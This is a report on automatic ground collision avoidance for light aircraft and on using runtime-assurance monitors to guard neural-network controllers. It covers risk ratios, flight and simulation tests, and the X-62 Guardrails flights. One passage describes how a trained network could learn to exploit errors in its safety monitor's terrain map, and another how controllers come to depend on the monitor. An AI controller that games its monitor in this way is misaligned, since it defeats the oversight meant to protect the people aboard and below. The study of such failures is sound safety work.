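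They started with single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds, which face the least restrictive rules and have high CFIT rates. The FAA's *2025 General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) ranks CFIT fourth among the causes of fatal accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private, training and business flying. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a safety committee's estimate of about 40 CFIT accidents in a typical year, roughly half of them fatal.

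The current rules for these aircraft require a safe outcome and let the manufacturer propose how to demonstrate it. The manufacturer writes a design standard for its particular system, and the system must then meet that standard. LeClair and colleagues wanted to show that a manufacturer could assemble most of such a standard from existing guidance on autopilots, terrain warnings, airborne collision avoidance and digital maps.

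### Rules that assume a normal flight

Civil regulators grade each possible failure by its severity and limit how often it may happen. For the lightest aircraft, a "major" failure may occur at most once in 10,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 100,000 and a "catastrophic" one once in a million. No single failure may have a catastrophic result, however rare it is.

This approach assumes that the flight is going normally until equipment fails, but an automatic recovery starts when the flight is already going badly. Suppose a system saves 999 of 1,000 aircraft that are seconds from hitting a hill. LeClair and colleagues point out that under classical guidance, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for a catastrophic outcome. The guidance gives the system no credit for the 999 aircraft that would otherwise have crashed.

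Regulators have already made an exception for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS can occasionally give a false instruction, but the FAA accepts this small risk because the system prevents mid-air collisions. LeClair and colleagues propose treating ground collision avoidance the same way.

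### Counting the crashes that remain

The measure they borrow from TCAS is the risk ratio. Their prose describes it upside down, but their formula puts the risk with the system on top and splits it into three parts:

*risk ratio = (collisions outside coverage + failed recoveries + induced collisions) ÷ collisions without the system*

Collisions outside coverage are those the system is not designed to prevent, such as crashes with the landing gear down. For a light aircraft, they could include many wire strikes, since the proposed standard does not require protection from man-made obstacles. In a failed recovery, the system acts but the aircraft still hits the ground. In an induced collision, a false activation crashes an aircraft that was in no danger.

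Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a fleet would have 100 ground collisions over some period without the system. With it, the fleet has 10 collisions outside coverage, 5 failed recoveries and 5 induced collisions:

*risk ratio = (10 + 5 + 5) ÷ 100 = 0.20*

The system has cut the risk by four-fifths, even though it caused five crashes. It would do more harm than good only if it caused more than 85.

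The result depends heavily on how dangerous flying was to begin with. Testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) credits terrain displays and portable devices with reducing the rate of fatal CFIT accidents in general aviation by about 80 percent. Suppose the invented fleet gets such displays and its baseline falls from 100 collisions to 20. Collisions outside coverage and failed recoveries should fall in proportion, to 2 and 1. Induced collisions stay at 5, because a false hill in the map can trigger a fly-up however careful the pilot is:

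*risk ratio = (2 + 1 + 5) ÷ 20 = 0.40*

The estimated benefit of the same system is now half as large, and only 17 induced collisions would cancel it. A manufacturer that used accident records from before terrain displays became common would therefore overstate the benefit of its system.

### The proposed limits

LeClair and colleagues take most of their numerical limits from the FAA's guidance on TCAS. The table compares their limits with the ordinary limits for the lightest aircraft, all per flight hour.

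| What goes wrong | Severity | Proposed limit | Ordinary limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation in cruise over mountains | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| System fails to perform when needed | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Fault creates a collision risk near an airport | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Fault creates a collision risk en route | Hazardous | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

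For aircraft flying continuously at low altitude in mountains, they would allow up to one nuisance activation every 10 hours.

They describe the limits on induced risk as a significant departure from classical practice, even for the lightest aircraft. That is true near airports, where the limit is ten times looser, but the en route limit is the ordinary one. They would concede much more on failures to perform, accepting a rate a thousand times higher. This fits their view that failing to save an aircraft is much less serious than endangering a safe one.

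In the TCAS guidance, the limit for failure to perform covers reliability and availability, meaning how often the equipment breaks down. It would make no sense as a crash rate, because light aircraft hit the ground far less than once in 1,000 hours. But LeClair and colleagues also use 1 in 1,000 for the share of attempted recoveries that may fail, which is the figure that matters for the risk ratio.

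They justify this second use by comparing the system with a pilot. Suppose the system intervenes when one pilot in 1,000 would crash. It then has to fail less often than once in 1,000 recoveries, or the aircraft would be safer without it. The reasoning is sound, but it makes the required reliability depend on when the system acts. If the system waited until one pilot in ten would crash, it could fail in almost a tenth of recoveries and still improve safety. Nobody has measured how the chance of a crash rises as the available reaction time runs out, so the 1 in 1,000 figure is an illustration.

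### Whether the limits guarantee a benefit

A system could meet all of these limits and still kill more people than it saves if the limits are loose compared with the number of crashes there are to prevent.

The University of Tulsa evaluated a light-aircraft version of the system for the FAA. The resulting report, *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2 percent of fatal accidents in general aviation. At the FAA's 2019 baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, that is up to about 2.6 preventable fatal accidents per million hours.

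The en route limit allows ten induced collision risks per million hours, and the limit near airports allows 100. Most of these would not end in a crash, because the pilot would cancel the manoeuvre or the aircraft would miss the obstacle. But if more than about a quarter of the en route cases were fatal, a system that only just met the limit would cause more fatal accidents than it could prevent. Near airports, the threshold is about one in 40.

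The system would probably prevent fewer accidents than the 26.2 percent implies, which leaves a smaller margin for accidents it induces. That figure includes 16 percent of accidents in which the pilot loses control, but LeClair and colleagues say the system would not have to recover an aircraft that is out of control.

A regulator could not infer a risk ratio below one from the limits alone. The manufacturer would also have to estimate how often a false activation ends in a crash. The limits do not imply that a real system would be dangerous, since it could do much better than they require.

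### Software level and independence from the autopilot

Aviation authorities assign software a *design assurance level*, which determines how rigorously its makers must develop and test it. The levels run from A, the strictest, to E. LeClair and colleagues arrive at level C for a light aircraft, which the rules for this class require because the worst single failure they foresee is hazardous. In a larger aircraft, the same failure could require a stricter level.

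However, a failure rate per flight hour is an awkward measure for software, because a programming error produces the same result every time the conditions that trigger it arise, whereas components wear out more or less at random. LeClair and colleagues doubt that flight tests and simulator sessions can measure such rates, and recommend Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model through thousands of randomly chosen conditions.

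The argument for level C also requires the collision avoidance system to be independent of the autopilot. The system would send the autopilot a request, much as navigation equipment does, and the autopilot would carry it out at its normal rates and within its own limits.

The distinction matters because of the risk of a *hardover*, in which a fault drives a control surface to its physical limit at full speed. The rules forbid a single malfunction from causing this in more than one axis, such as pitch and roll together. If the autopilot is independent, a false request can at worst cause a "command hardover", an unwanted manoeuvre at ordinary rates. If the system could bypass the autopilot's limits, the FAA would have to treat it as part of the autopilot, and LeClair and colleagues' argument for a lower severity would no longer apply.

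The F-16's hybrid computer used a similar arrangement, with the fly-up commands entering ahead of the original analog circuits. Light aircraft have an extra problem, because autopilot manuals often prohibit use close to the ground, where a ground collision system most needs the autopilot. On the Piper Cherokee, for example, the pilot has to disengage one Garmin autopilot below 800 feet, or 200 feet on approach. LeClair and colleagues propose an exception for emergency use, which the manufacturer would have to support with test results.

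### The lesson of the 737 MAX

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In both, software meant to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high had acted repeatedly on false readings from a single sensor. LeClair and colleagues apply the lesson by giving induced collisions a separate term in the ratio and a separate limit.

They argue that a false ground-avoidance manoeuvre would be tolerable for three reasons. First, the autopilot moves the controls at normal rates. Second, the manoeuvre is usually a climb, whereas a stall-protection system acting on false readings from an iced-up airspeed sensor could pitch the aircraft down. Third, the pilot can disconnect the autopilot or overpower it.

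The point about direction is the most convincing, since a needless climb generally moves an aircraft away from the nearest danger. But the aircraft could climb into cloud or toward other traffic, or lose too much speed if nobody adds power. The comparison with stall protection is weaker evidence. It shows that regulators have accepted a more severe hazard elsewhere, but they also certified the 737 MAX software.

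Moderate control rates and an off switch did not save the 737 MAX crews either. The pilots could cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down, but first they had to work out what was happening amid several misleading warnings. Because the outcome depends on the crew's response, LeClair and colleagues would require the manufacturer to provide a dedicated alert and an emergency procedure in the flight manual.

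Although the system is built for pilots who cannot respond, it can rely on the pilot to correct false activations, because these can happen at any time and the pilot is alert for most of a flight. The decision is hardest in cloud or at night, when even an alert pilot has only seconds to decide whether to cancel. A convincing certification case would need tests of how often ordinary private pilots choose correctly, because the whole estimate of induced collisions depends on it.

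### From a model aircraft to a Cessna

NASA had begun moving the fighter software to small aircraft more than a decade before the roadmap. sUAS News' *Are These the DROIDs You're Looking For?* (2011) quotes Jack Ryan, the project's chief engineer, who wanted to show that the software would work on a hobby-grade drone as well as a fighter. The team used the Dryden Remotely Operated Integrated Drone, or DROID, a model aircraft that NASA also flew for education and pilot practice.

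Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) describes how the engineers turned the software into an Android app and linked it to the drone's autopilot. In the 2012 flights, nearly all the drone's recoveries were turns.

Turning is important for a light aircraft because it cannot pull up like an F-16. A light aircraft flying at 75 knots and climbing at 700 feet per minute needs about a mile to climb 500 feet, so it could not clear a ridge that high half a mile ahead. At the same speed and 45 degrees of bank, it can turn through 90 degrees within about 500 feet of forward travel, not counting the distance it covers while rolling into the bank. The turn requires only about 1.4 g, which is within the usual range of a light-aircraft autopilot.

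NASA later built the drone's algorithms into a larger program, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which follows the approach of ASTM F3269, the standard practice for runtime assurance. EVAA can run several safety monitors at once, and it ranks protecting people first, then protecting property, then completing the mission.

For a light aircraft, the collision monitor predicts three escape maneuvers: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. Like the multi-escape versions tested on a Learjet, it waits until the last workable one is about to fail, then flies it. Hook and colleagues call this rule "last man standing".

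The manoeuvre also ends differently. The F-16 returns control to the pilot once its path is clear, but LeClair and colleagues recommend that a civil system normally keep climbing on the heading it has reached, because a private pilot may be slower to understand what has happened. They advise against levelling off, which could send the aircraft back toward the same hill.

### What the 53 flights found

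LeClair and colleagues tested EVAA on 53 flights and reported low nuisance rates. Their research aircraft had a commercially available autopilot, cockpit display and automatic throttle. They re-created CFIT accidents from US National Transportation Safety Board files, and the system avoided the terrain. They also flew en route, around airports and at 500 feet.

The authors report that the trial also revealed "critical deficiencies" in the software, which they leave to a separate technical report, but the roadmap gives some indication of the problems. Pilots judged some activations to be nuisances, and system errors caused others. The authors also warn that one calculation per second has historically been too slow to prevent nuisances; the F-16 makes 12 per second.

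The most useful finding was that an existing test for unwanted alerts did not identify known nuisance activations. Standards for terrain warnings specify situations in which equipment must not give an alert. LeClair and colleagues checked the system's activations against these standards, and every activation passed, including the confirmed nuisances and the ones caused by system errors.

Converting the standard into reaction time shows why. In cruise, it forbids an alert only if the aircraft would still be more than 500 feet above the terrain 20 seconds later. From 500 feet, an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute could continue for another 383 feet, or 11.5 seconds, before it needed the remaining 117 feet or so to level off with a 2 g pull. The pilot would therefore have 31.5 seconds to react. At 250 feet per minute, the pilot would have 137 seconds. Equipment could therefore interrupt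 a pilot who had more than two minutes to react and still meet the standard. LeClair and colleagues would keep the standard's clearance heights but let pilots fly without interruption down to 500 feet in cruise and 250 feet near airports.

A 61-hour trial provides little evidence about rare faults. Even if none of the activations had created a collision risk, the true rate of such activations could have been as high as one per 20 flight hours, at 95 percent confidence. Showing through flight testing alone that the system meets the proposed en route limit would take about 300,000 hours without such an activation.

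### The Tulsa evaluation

University of Tulsa researchers tested a newer version of EVAA by simulating many dangerous approaches to measure protection, then replaying recordings of ordinary flights to measure nuisances.

For the protection test, the researchers modelled a Cessna 172, a common training aircraft, over part of southern California that is half flat and half mountainous. Each run started with a random position, speed, bank angle and wind, and one autopilot flew the aircraft toward the ground. If the collision monitor triggered a recovery, a second autopilot flew the manoeuvre. Of 64,493 simulated conditions, 49,804 led to an activation, and 771 of those ended in a crash, giving a protection rate of 98.45 percent. The researchers discarded one other crash, which happened without an activation, because the aircraft had started too close to the terrain.

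Nearly 99 percent of the recoveries were turns, which supports having several escape maneuvers. Right turns succeeded 98.8 percent of the time and left turns 96.6 percent, probably because the software predicted left turns less accurately. Many of the crashes happened in high mountains near stalling speed, where a small aircraft has little spare power or lift.

The test included nearly 50,000 activations, so chance hardly affects the result, but the assumptions matter more. The researchers had tuned the software's predictions to the same simulated aircraft they used in the test, and the predictions would be less accurate for a real Cessna with a worn engine. The failure rate of 1.55 percent is also about 15 times the 1 in 1,000 that LeClair and colleagues suggest for attempted recoveries. That rate would still be good enough for aircraft that were certain to crash, as most of the simulated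 ones probably were, but it would be too high for a system that often took over from pilots who were about to recover by themselves.

The nuisance test suggests that this version would often have activated during ordinary flights. Hook and colleagues collected position broadcasts from Cessna 172s flying near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021. They estimated each aircraft's bank and flight path from the broadcasts and fed the results to the software. Of the 8,241 recorded flights, 34 percent would have had at least one activation.

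In total there were 6,757 activations in 3,377 hours, or two an hour. That is 20 times the highest nuisance rate in the roadmap, which applies to continuous low flying in mountains. The 53-flight trial's low nuisance rate is hard to compare with this because the trial used different software and its test pilots flew planned routes. Many of the Van Nuys flights were training flights that repeatedly circled the airport and landed.

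Some of the 6,757 activations were not the software's fault. In a small share of cases, the broadcasts contained false altitudes. Others were reasonable, as when a pilot practised an emergency landing away from any runway. But most happened near runways and had a simple cause.

EVAA suppresses activations inside a rectangle drawn around each known runway so that aircraft can land. In the March flights, this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819. But the rectangles were too narrow. Pilots practising touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft takes off again without stopping, often triggered the system just before they entered the rectangle. Satellite positioning errors could also make an aircraft on the runway appear to be outside the rectangle. A student flying repeated circuits could trigger the same activation on every circuit.

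Hook and colleagues propose suppressing activations within a set distance of the nearest runway instead. LeClair and colleagues also favour strong suppression near airports, because the pilot has the least time to correct a false manoeuvre there. The drawback is that the aircraft loses protection from hills near the airport. In the invented fleet with 100 collisions, suppose that this moves 20 of them outside coverage but reduces failed recoveries from 5 to 4 and induced collisions from 5 to 2. The risk ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.36:

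*risk ratio = (30 + 4 + 2) ÷ 100 = 0.36*

This is worse in theory but probably a good tradeoff in practice, because few pilots would leave a system on if it interrupted them twice an hour.

The engineers may be able to make up some of that loss. Most of the simulated recoveries cleared the ground by more than the 50-foot buffer, so the software could often wait longer before acting.

Neither test measured induced collisions. Hook and colleagues warn that an automatic manoeuvre during take-off or landing could endanger the aircraft, but they did not simulate what would have happened after each false activation at Van Nuys. At two activations an hour, the system would exceed the proposed limit near airports if more than one activation in 20,000 created a collision risk.

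### Certification so far

No automatic ground collision avoidance system was available for general aviation when the Tulsa researchers wrote, and no manufacturer appears to have certified one by December 2026. Companies are still getting approval for warning equipment, such as the Honeywell unit for business jets described in Aviation Week's *Avcon Granted STC Approval For Ground Proximity System*. Some light-aircraft autopilots cannot combine the aircraft's position with terrain data, according to Walsh, so their owners would need more than new software.

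The certified system most similar to Auto GCAS is Garmin Autoland, which can land an aircraft in an emergency if the pilot is unable to. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it was first certified in 2020 and is now available on more than 15 models. LeClair and colleagues cite Autoland as a precedent for relaxing the usual redundancy requirements when the alternative is probably a fatal crash.

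Garmin Autoland is a useful precedent for the principle, but it does not settle the question of false activations. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which ended successfully. Autoland also operates over minutes, so a pilot who sees it start by mistake has time to switch it off. A ground collision system would have to intervene seconds before impact, often while the pilot was awake and flying.

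## Applying the precedent to autonomous and learned controllers

Nobody can verify that a fighter pilot will always fly safely. Even a well-trained pilot may faint in a turn or lose track of the horizon, and no model of the brain can predict when. Auto GCAS does not need such a model because it only checks whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground. Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers could put the same kind of safeguard around a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training instead of from written rules. Hobbs and Li point out that engineers can read all of those numbers and still not understand how they combine, which makes a network about as opaque as a pilot.

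The usual remedy for an unreliable part in aviation is to install three or four copies and put their outputs to a vote. Hobbs and Li doubt that this would help much with AI, which can fail in unfamiliar ways. Identical copies of a network would all make the same mistake, a problem that a separate monitor avoids. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor also does not become harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to verify it again when they change that controller. Hobbs and Li consider runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until researchers can prove more about neural networks directly.

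They also state that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning. Its saves and test recoveries are therefore evidence about how one monitor and one backup work with trained pilots, not about how a learned controller would behave in the pilot's place.

### The constraint set and the safe set

The formal version of the argument compares the safe set, C_S, from which the backup can always keep the aircraft safe, with the larger *constraint set*, C_A, of all states that do not yet break the safety rule. For ground collisions, C_A contains every state above the mapped ground plus the buffer.

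Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it is in the constraint set, but braking can no longer save it. If the car is at distance *d* from the wall, moving at speed *v*, and can brake at a constant rate *a*, the boundary of the safe set is simple:

*the car is safe if v² ≤ 2ad*

A car heading towards a wall at 100 miles per hour, braking at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 125 metres to stop, so it leaves the safe set about 125 metres before the wall.

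Hobbs and colleagues call this an *explicit* safe set, because engineers can calculate its boundary in advance, so the computer only has to check which side the car is on. They warn that the calculation can become intractable for complex systems. For an F-16 over mountains, the boundary would depend on speed, attitude, weight and the shape of the terrain in every direction.

Auto GCAS instead tests one state at a time, by simulating the fly-up from it. Hobbs and colleagues class it as an "implicit Simplex" design. It is implicit because nobody ever writes down the boundary, and *Simplex* is the name for runtime assurance that switches completely from the primary controller to the backup. The general test is:

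*x is in C_S if the backup, starting from x, stays in C_A for T seconds and ends in C_b*

Here C_b is the *backup set*, a set of states in which the machine can safely remain for as long as necessary. Without it, a ten-second simulation would not show that the machine stays safe after those ten seconds. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of how to reach such a state. A car can pull over and stop, a drone can fly to an emergency landing place, and a group of fast aircraft can fly in separate circles until a human steps in.

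Auto GCAS only loosely meets this last condition. Its fly-up ends in a climb that the aircraft cannot sustain indefinitely, so the pilot must eventually take over.

### Six questions for a new application

Hobbs and colleagues suggest asking first whether an application needs runtime assurance. If a simple controller can do the job, or engineers can check the complex one exhaustively, a monitor only adds cost, more parts that can fail and another way for attackers to get in. The F-16's history suggests six further questions for applications that do need it.

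| What Auto GCAS has | What to ask of a new application |
|---|---|
| One measurable hazard, height above the ground | Can a computer calculate how close the machine is to causing harm? |
| A fixed, mapped obstacle | Will the obstacle still be in the same place when the escape ends? |
| A short, reliable escape | Can the software predict the whole escape accurately? |
| A safe state afterwards, at least for a while | How long can the machine stay there? |
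| A primary controller that seldom needs rescue | How often will the monitor have to act? |
| A pilot who resumes control | Who takes over, and how soon? |

The length of the escape matters because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they run. The F-16 has to predict less than ten seconds of a manoeuvre that its engineers have flown well over a thousand times. A cargo ship that needs several minutes to stop would have to predict the current and the movements of other ships throughout.

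### A favourable case: a drone near terrain

A small survey drone flown along hillsides by a neural network could fly into the ground, just as an F-16 could. The hills will not move, although the drone's map will miss some wires and new buildings.

The escape is short too. NASA's small drone avoided terrain by climbing or turning. More recently, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes outdoor flights in which a safety filter stopped a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, that was flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour before it crossed a virtual wall. A quadrotor can then hover, which is a better safe state than the F-16's climb, but only until the battery runs down. A fixed-wing drone would have to circle instead.

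Much of the difficulty in designing Auto GCAS came from having to delay its intervention until pilots would no longer object. The drone is flown by a network, so there is no pilot to get annoyed and switch the monitor off. Engineers can therefore make the monitor act earlier, as long as the drone still gets close enough to do its survey.

The last two questions are harder. Nobody knows how often the network will fly toward a hill until someone measures it. Returning control is also riskier than it was over Arizona, where the student had woken up by the end of the fly-up. A network has no equivalent of waking up, so if an error in its training made it steer toward the hill, it will probably do so again when it approaches the same hill.

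Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between *recovery* controllers, which return control as soon as possible, and *reversionary* controllers, which finish the task themselves in a simpler way. Auto GCAS is a recovery controller. The drone probably needs both, so that after two or three interventions on one flight, a simple reversionary controller takes over and flies it home.

### An unfavourable case: dense traffic

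Distance to another aircraft is as easy to define as height above the ground, but the other aircraft is moving and may also be manoeuvring to avoid a collision. The number of pairs that could conflict also grows quickly, reaching 105 with fifteen aircraft.

Mehmood and colleagues tackled this problem in simulation, using F-16 models that all flew toward the centre of a circle. For the backup they used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had mostly analysed that system with two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks allowed two to pass within 175 feet of each other, inside the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. With fifteen, two collided.

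The researchers left the networks as they were and added a *decision module* that always holds a complete plan it has found to be safe. At each step, the backup proposes a new plan that starts with the primary controller's next command. The module simulates this plan and accepts it only if all the aircraft stay apart and end up flying away from one another. Otherwise it continues with the stored plan. Because the group starts with a safe plan and only replaces it with another safe plan, it stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. The required separation was 1,500 feet, and the closest pass was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen.

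This result is impressive because neither the primary controller nor the backup has to be trustworthy. But the proof assumes that the module's model of the aircraft is accurate and that its check is correct. In the traffic simulations, the module also checked one plan for the whole group, so every aircraft had to fly its part, whereas real traffic includes pilots who don't know the plan.

Computing time is another obstacle. On the researchers' laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but it would run less than four times faster than real time if it simulated fifteen in turn. The module chose a new command every two seconds, which would leave time to simulate only about seven seconds of flight, and crossing the 90,000-foot circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster code would help. If a check is late, the aircraft only keep following the stored plan, but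 if every check were late, the primary controller's commands would never be used.

Some harms have no measurable boundary. If the survey drone's network started following people around, the monitor could calculate the drone's distance from each person, but no distance separates harassment from filming a crowd. Developers could train a second network to detect harassment, but the monitor would then be as hard to verify as the controller it monitors. The monitor would also have no equivalent of the last moment to pull up, because the harm may be done before anyone can say that it has begun.

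### How often the monitor has to act

A learned controller might need rescuing far more often than a pilot does. A backup that works almost every time protects a pilot very well partly because the pilot hardly ever needs it:

*crashes per hour = rescues needed per hour × share of rescues that fail*

Auto GCAS made about 1.7 saves a year until July 2020. If the 640 eligible aircraft each flew 300 hours a year, that is roughly one save in 110,000 hours. If one fly-up in 557 failed, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the flight tests, the fleet would lose an aircraft to a failed fly-up about once in 60 million hours. With the same monitor and backup, a learned controller that needed rescuing once an hour would crash every 557 hours on average. Even if it needed rescuing only once in 200 hours, it would crash about as often as the F-16 pilots would have without Auto GCAS.

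Training could make this worse by teaching a network to exploit the monitor's mistakes. If developers train the network in a simulator that uses the monitor's own terrain map, the network receives no penalty for flying low over a hill that the map shows as lower than it is. A pilot has no reason to look for such places, but a network rewarded for flying low might learn to fly there.

Developers can at least measure the problem before the aircraft enters service. Hobbs and colleagues propose recording how long the backup is in control and how much it changes the primary controller's commands. A developer could set a limit on backup takeovers per hour and refuse to fly any network that exceeds it.

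### Learning to depend on the monitor

A network trained with a monitor may never learn to stay safe without one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, to train 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation. They then tested each controller with the monitor on and with it off.

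They found that controllers "sometimes" became dependent. All the pendulum controllers in the table below the researchers' main finding managed without the monitor, but the docking results were mixed. These are the average success rates for one training method and one type of monitor:

| Docking task | Penalty for needing the monitor | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
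| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

A small penalty for each intervention by the monitor made controllers less likely to depend on it, but did not prevent dependence in the two-dimensional task. Chance also had a large effect, since controllers that differed only in their random starting point could turn out dependent or independent. A developer therefore has to test the particular network that will fly, because results from another network trained the same way may not apply.

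One reply, made in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), is that dependence on the monitor does no harm if the monitor is always there. The paper also notes that developers can reduce the dependence. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network trained behind a safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. Developers therefore do not have to give up performance for protection, at least when the filter works perfectly.

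But the F-16's monitor, Auto GCAS, is sometimes unavailable, for instance when its navigation data fail. An F-16 pilot can usually fly safely without it. A neural network that depends on its monitor might not be able to, and a single failed sensor could both disable the monitor and cause the network to make errors. This risk is a good reason to take seriously a caveat from Hobbs and colleagues, who expect runtime assurance to increase confidence in a system's safety but say that it does not replace "some level of confidence" in the primary controller.

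### When monitors disagree

An autonomous aircraft will probably need several monitors, and their escape manoeuvres may conflict. Suppose an aircraft is flying low while another descends toward it from above. It could climb to avoid the ground or descend to avoid the other aircraft, but there may be no manoeuvre that avoids both. Because each monitor checks only its own hazard, the aircraft can be in both monitors' safe sets and still be unable to escape both hazards.

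Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways of combining safety monitors. NASA's EVAA software keeps the monitors separate and responds to the most critical threat first, as a pilot would. This makes each monitor easier to verify and replace, but the aircraft might cross into forbidden airspace while avoiding a hill. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, developed for fighters, accounts for the ground and other aircraft together and can choose a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

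Separate monitors also have to act in the right order. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines a neural network flight controller with three layers of protection: a human safety pilot, a monitor for limits such as angle of attack and speed, and software that avoids collisions and forbidden airspace. The collision software has to work within the thresholds of the other two. If it commanded too steep a turn, for example, the limit monitor could interrupt the escape maneuver.

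*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes one controller for both tasks. A *geofence* is a virtual boundary around airspace that an aircraft must not leave or enter. A *control barrier function* is a function that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the controller may choose only commands that keep the function's value from falling below zero. According to Singletary and colleagues, who count this design among their own earlier work, researchers had studied such controllers for fixed-wing aircraft only in theory and simulation.

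### Barrier functions on an F-16

Singletary and colleagues then flew a related design, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test autonomous flight software. The US Air Force Test Pilot School made five flights with it at Edwards between 9 and 20 September 2024. Guardrails filtered two of the pilot's commands, load factor and roll rate. It had to keep the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g, at an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and on one side of a geofence. Some tests combined these limits.

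Like Auto GCAS, Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state. The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees, which takes the aircraft away from a geofence without changing its altitude. Guardrails then uses the smallest safety margin along the simulated path to decide how much control the pilot keeps:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command*

*λ = e^(−β × margin)*

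When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant *β* sets how late control shifts to the backup. If the pilot commands 0 g, the backup commands 2 g and λ is 0.8, the aircraft receives a command of 1.6 g. Guardrails enforces the g limits more simply, by cutting off any command outside them.

The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the geofence, while Guardrails kept the aircraft flying alongside it. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits over ten minutes. Guardrails completed all 14 planned tests.

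The VISTA example is in one way more relevant to learned controllers than the Auto GCAS record, because the VISTA pilot kept pushing against the limits, as a badly trained network might. F-16 pilots almost never reach the point where Auto GCAS has to act. Guardrails also let the aircraft keep flying at the edge of its permitted space, which it could not do if a system took over completely each time.

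The evidence is still limited. Fourteen successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The limits were also lines in open air, so a small breach would not have hurt anyone, and small breaches did occur. The measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the simple model in Guardrails did not fully capture how the real aircraft responds to a command, an error that could matter near the ground.

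Sharing control caused problems. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. Guardrails also began to act rather far from the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues could reduce the bobbing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some. They would have less reason to limit the backup's control if a network replaced the pilot.

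Guardrails has not yet been shown to avoid other aircraft, which the team left for future work. It also has not supervised a learned controller on VISTA. Singletary and colleagues present it as suitable for AI pilots, and VISTA can fly under one, but a human gave the commands in every test. Repeating the flights with a neural network in control would show how often the network reaches the limits when it is not directed to push against them.
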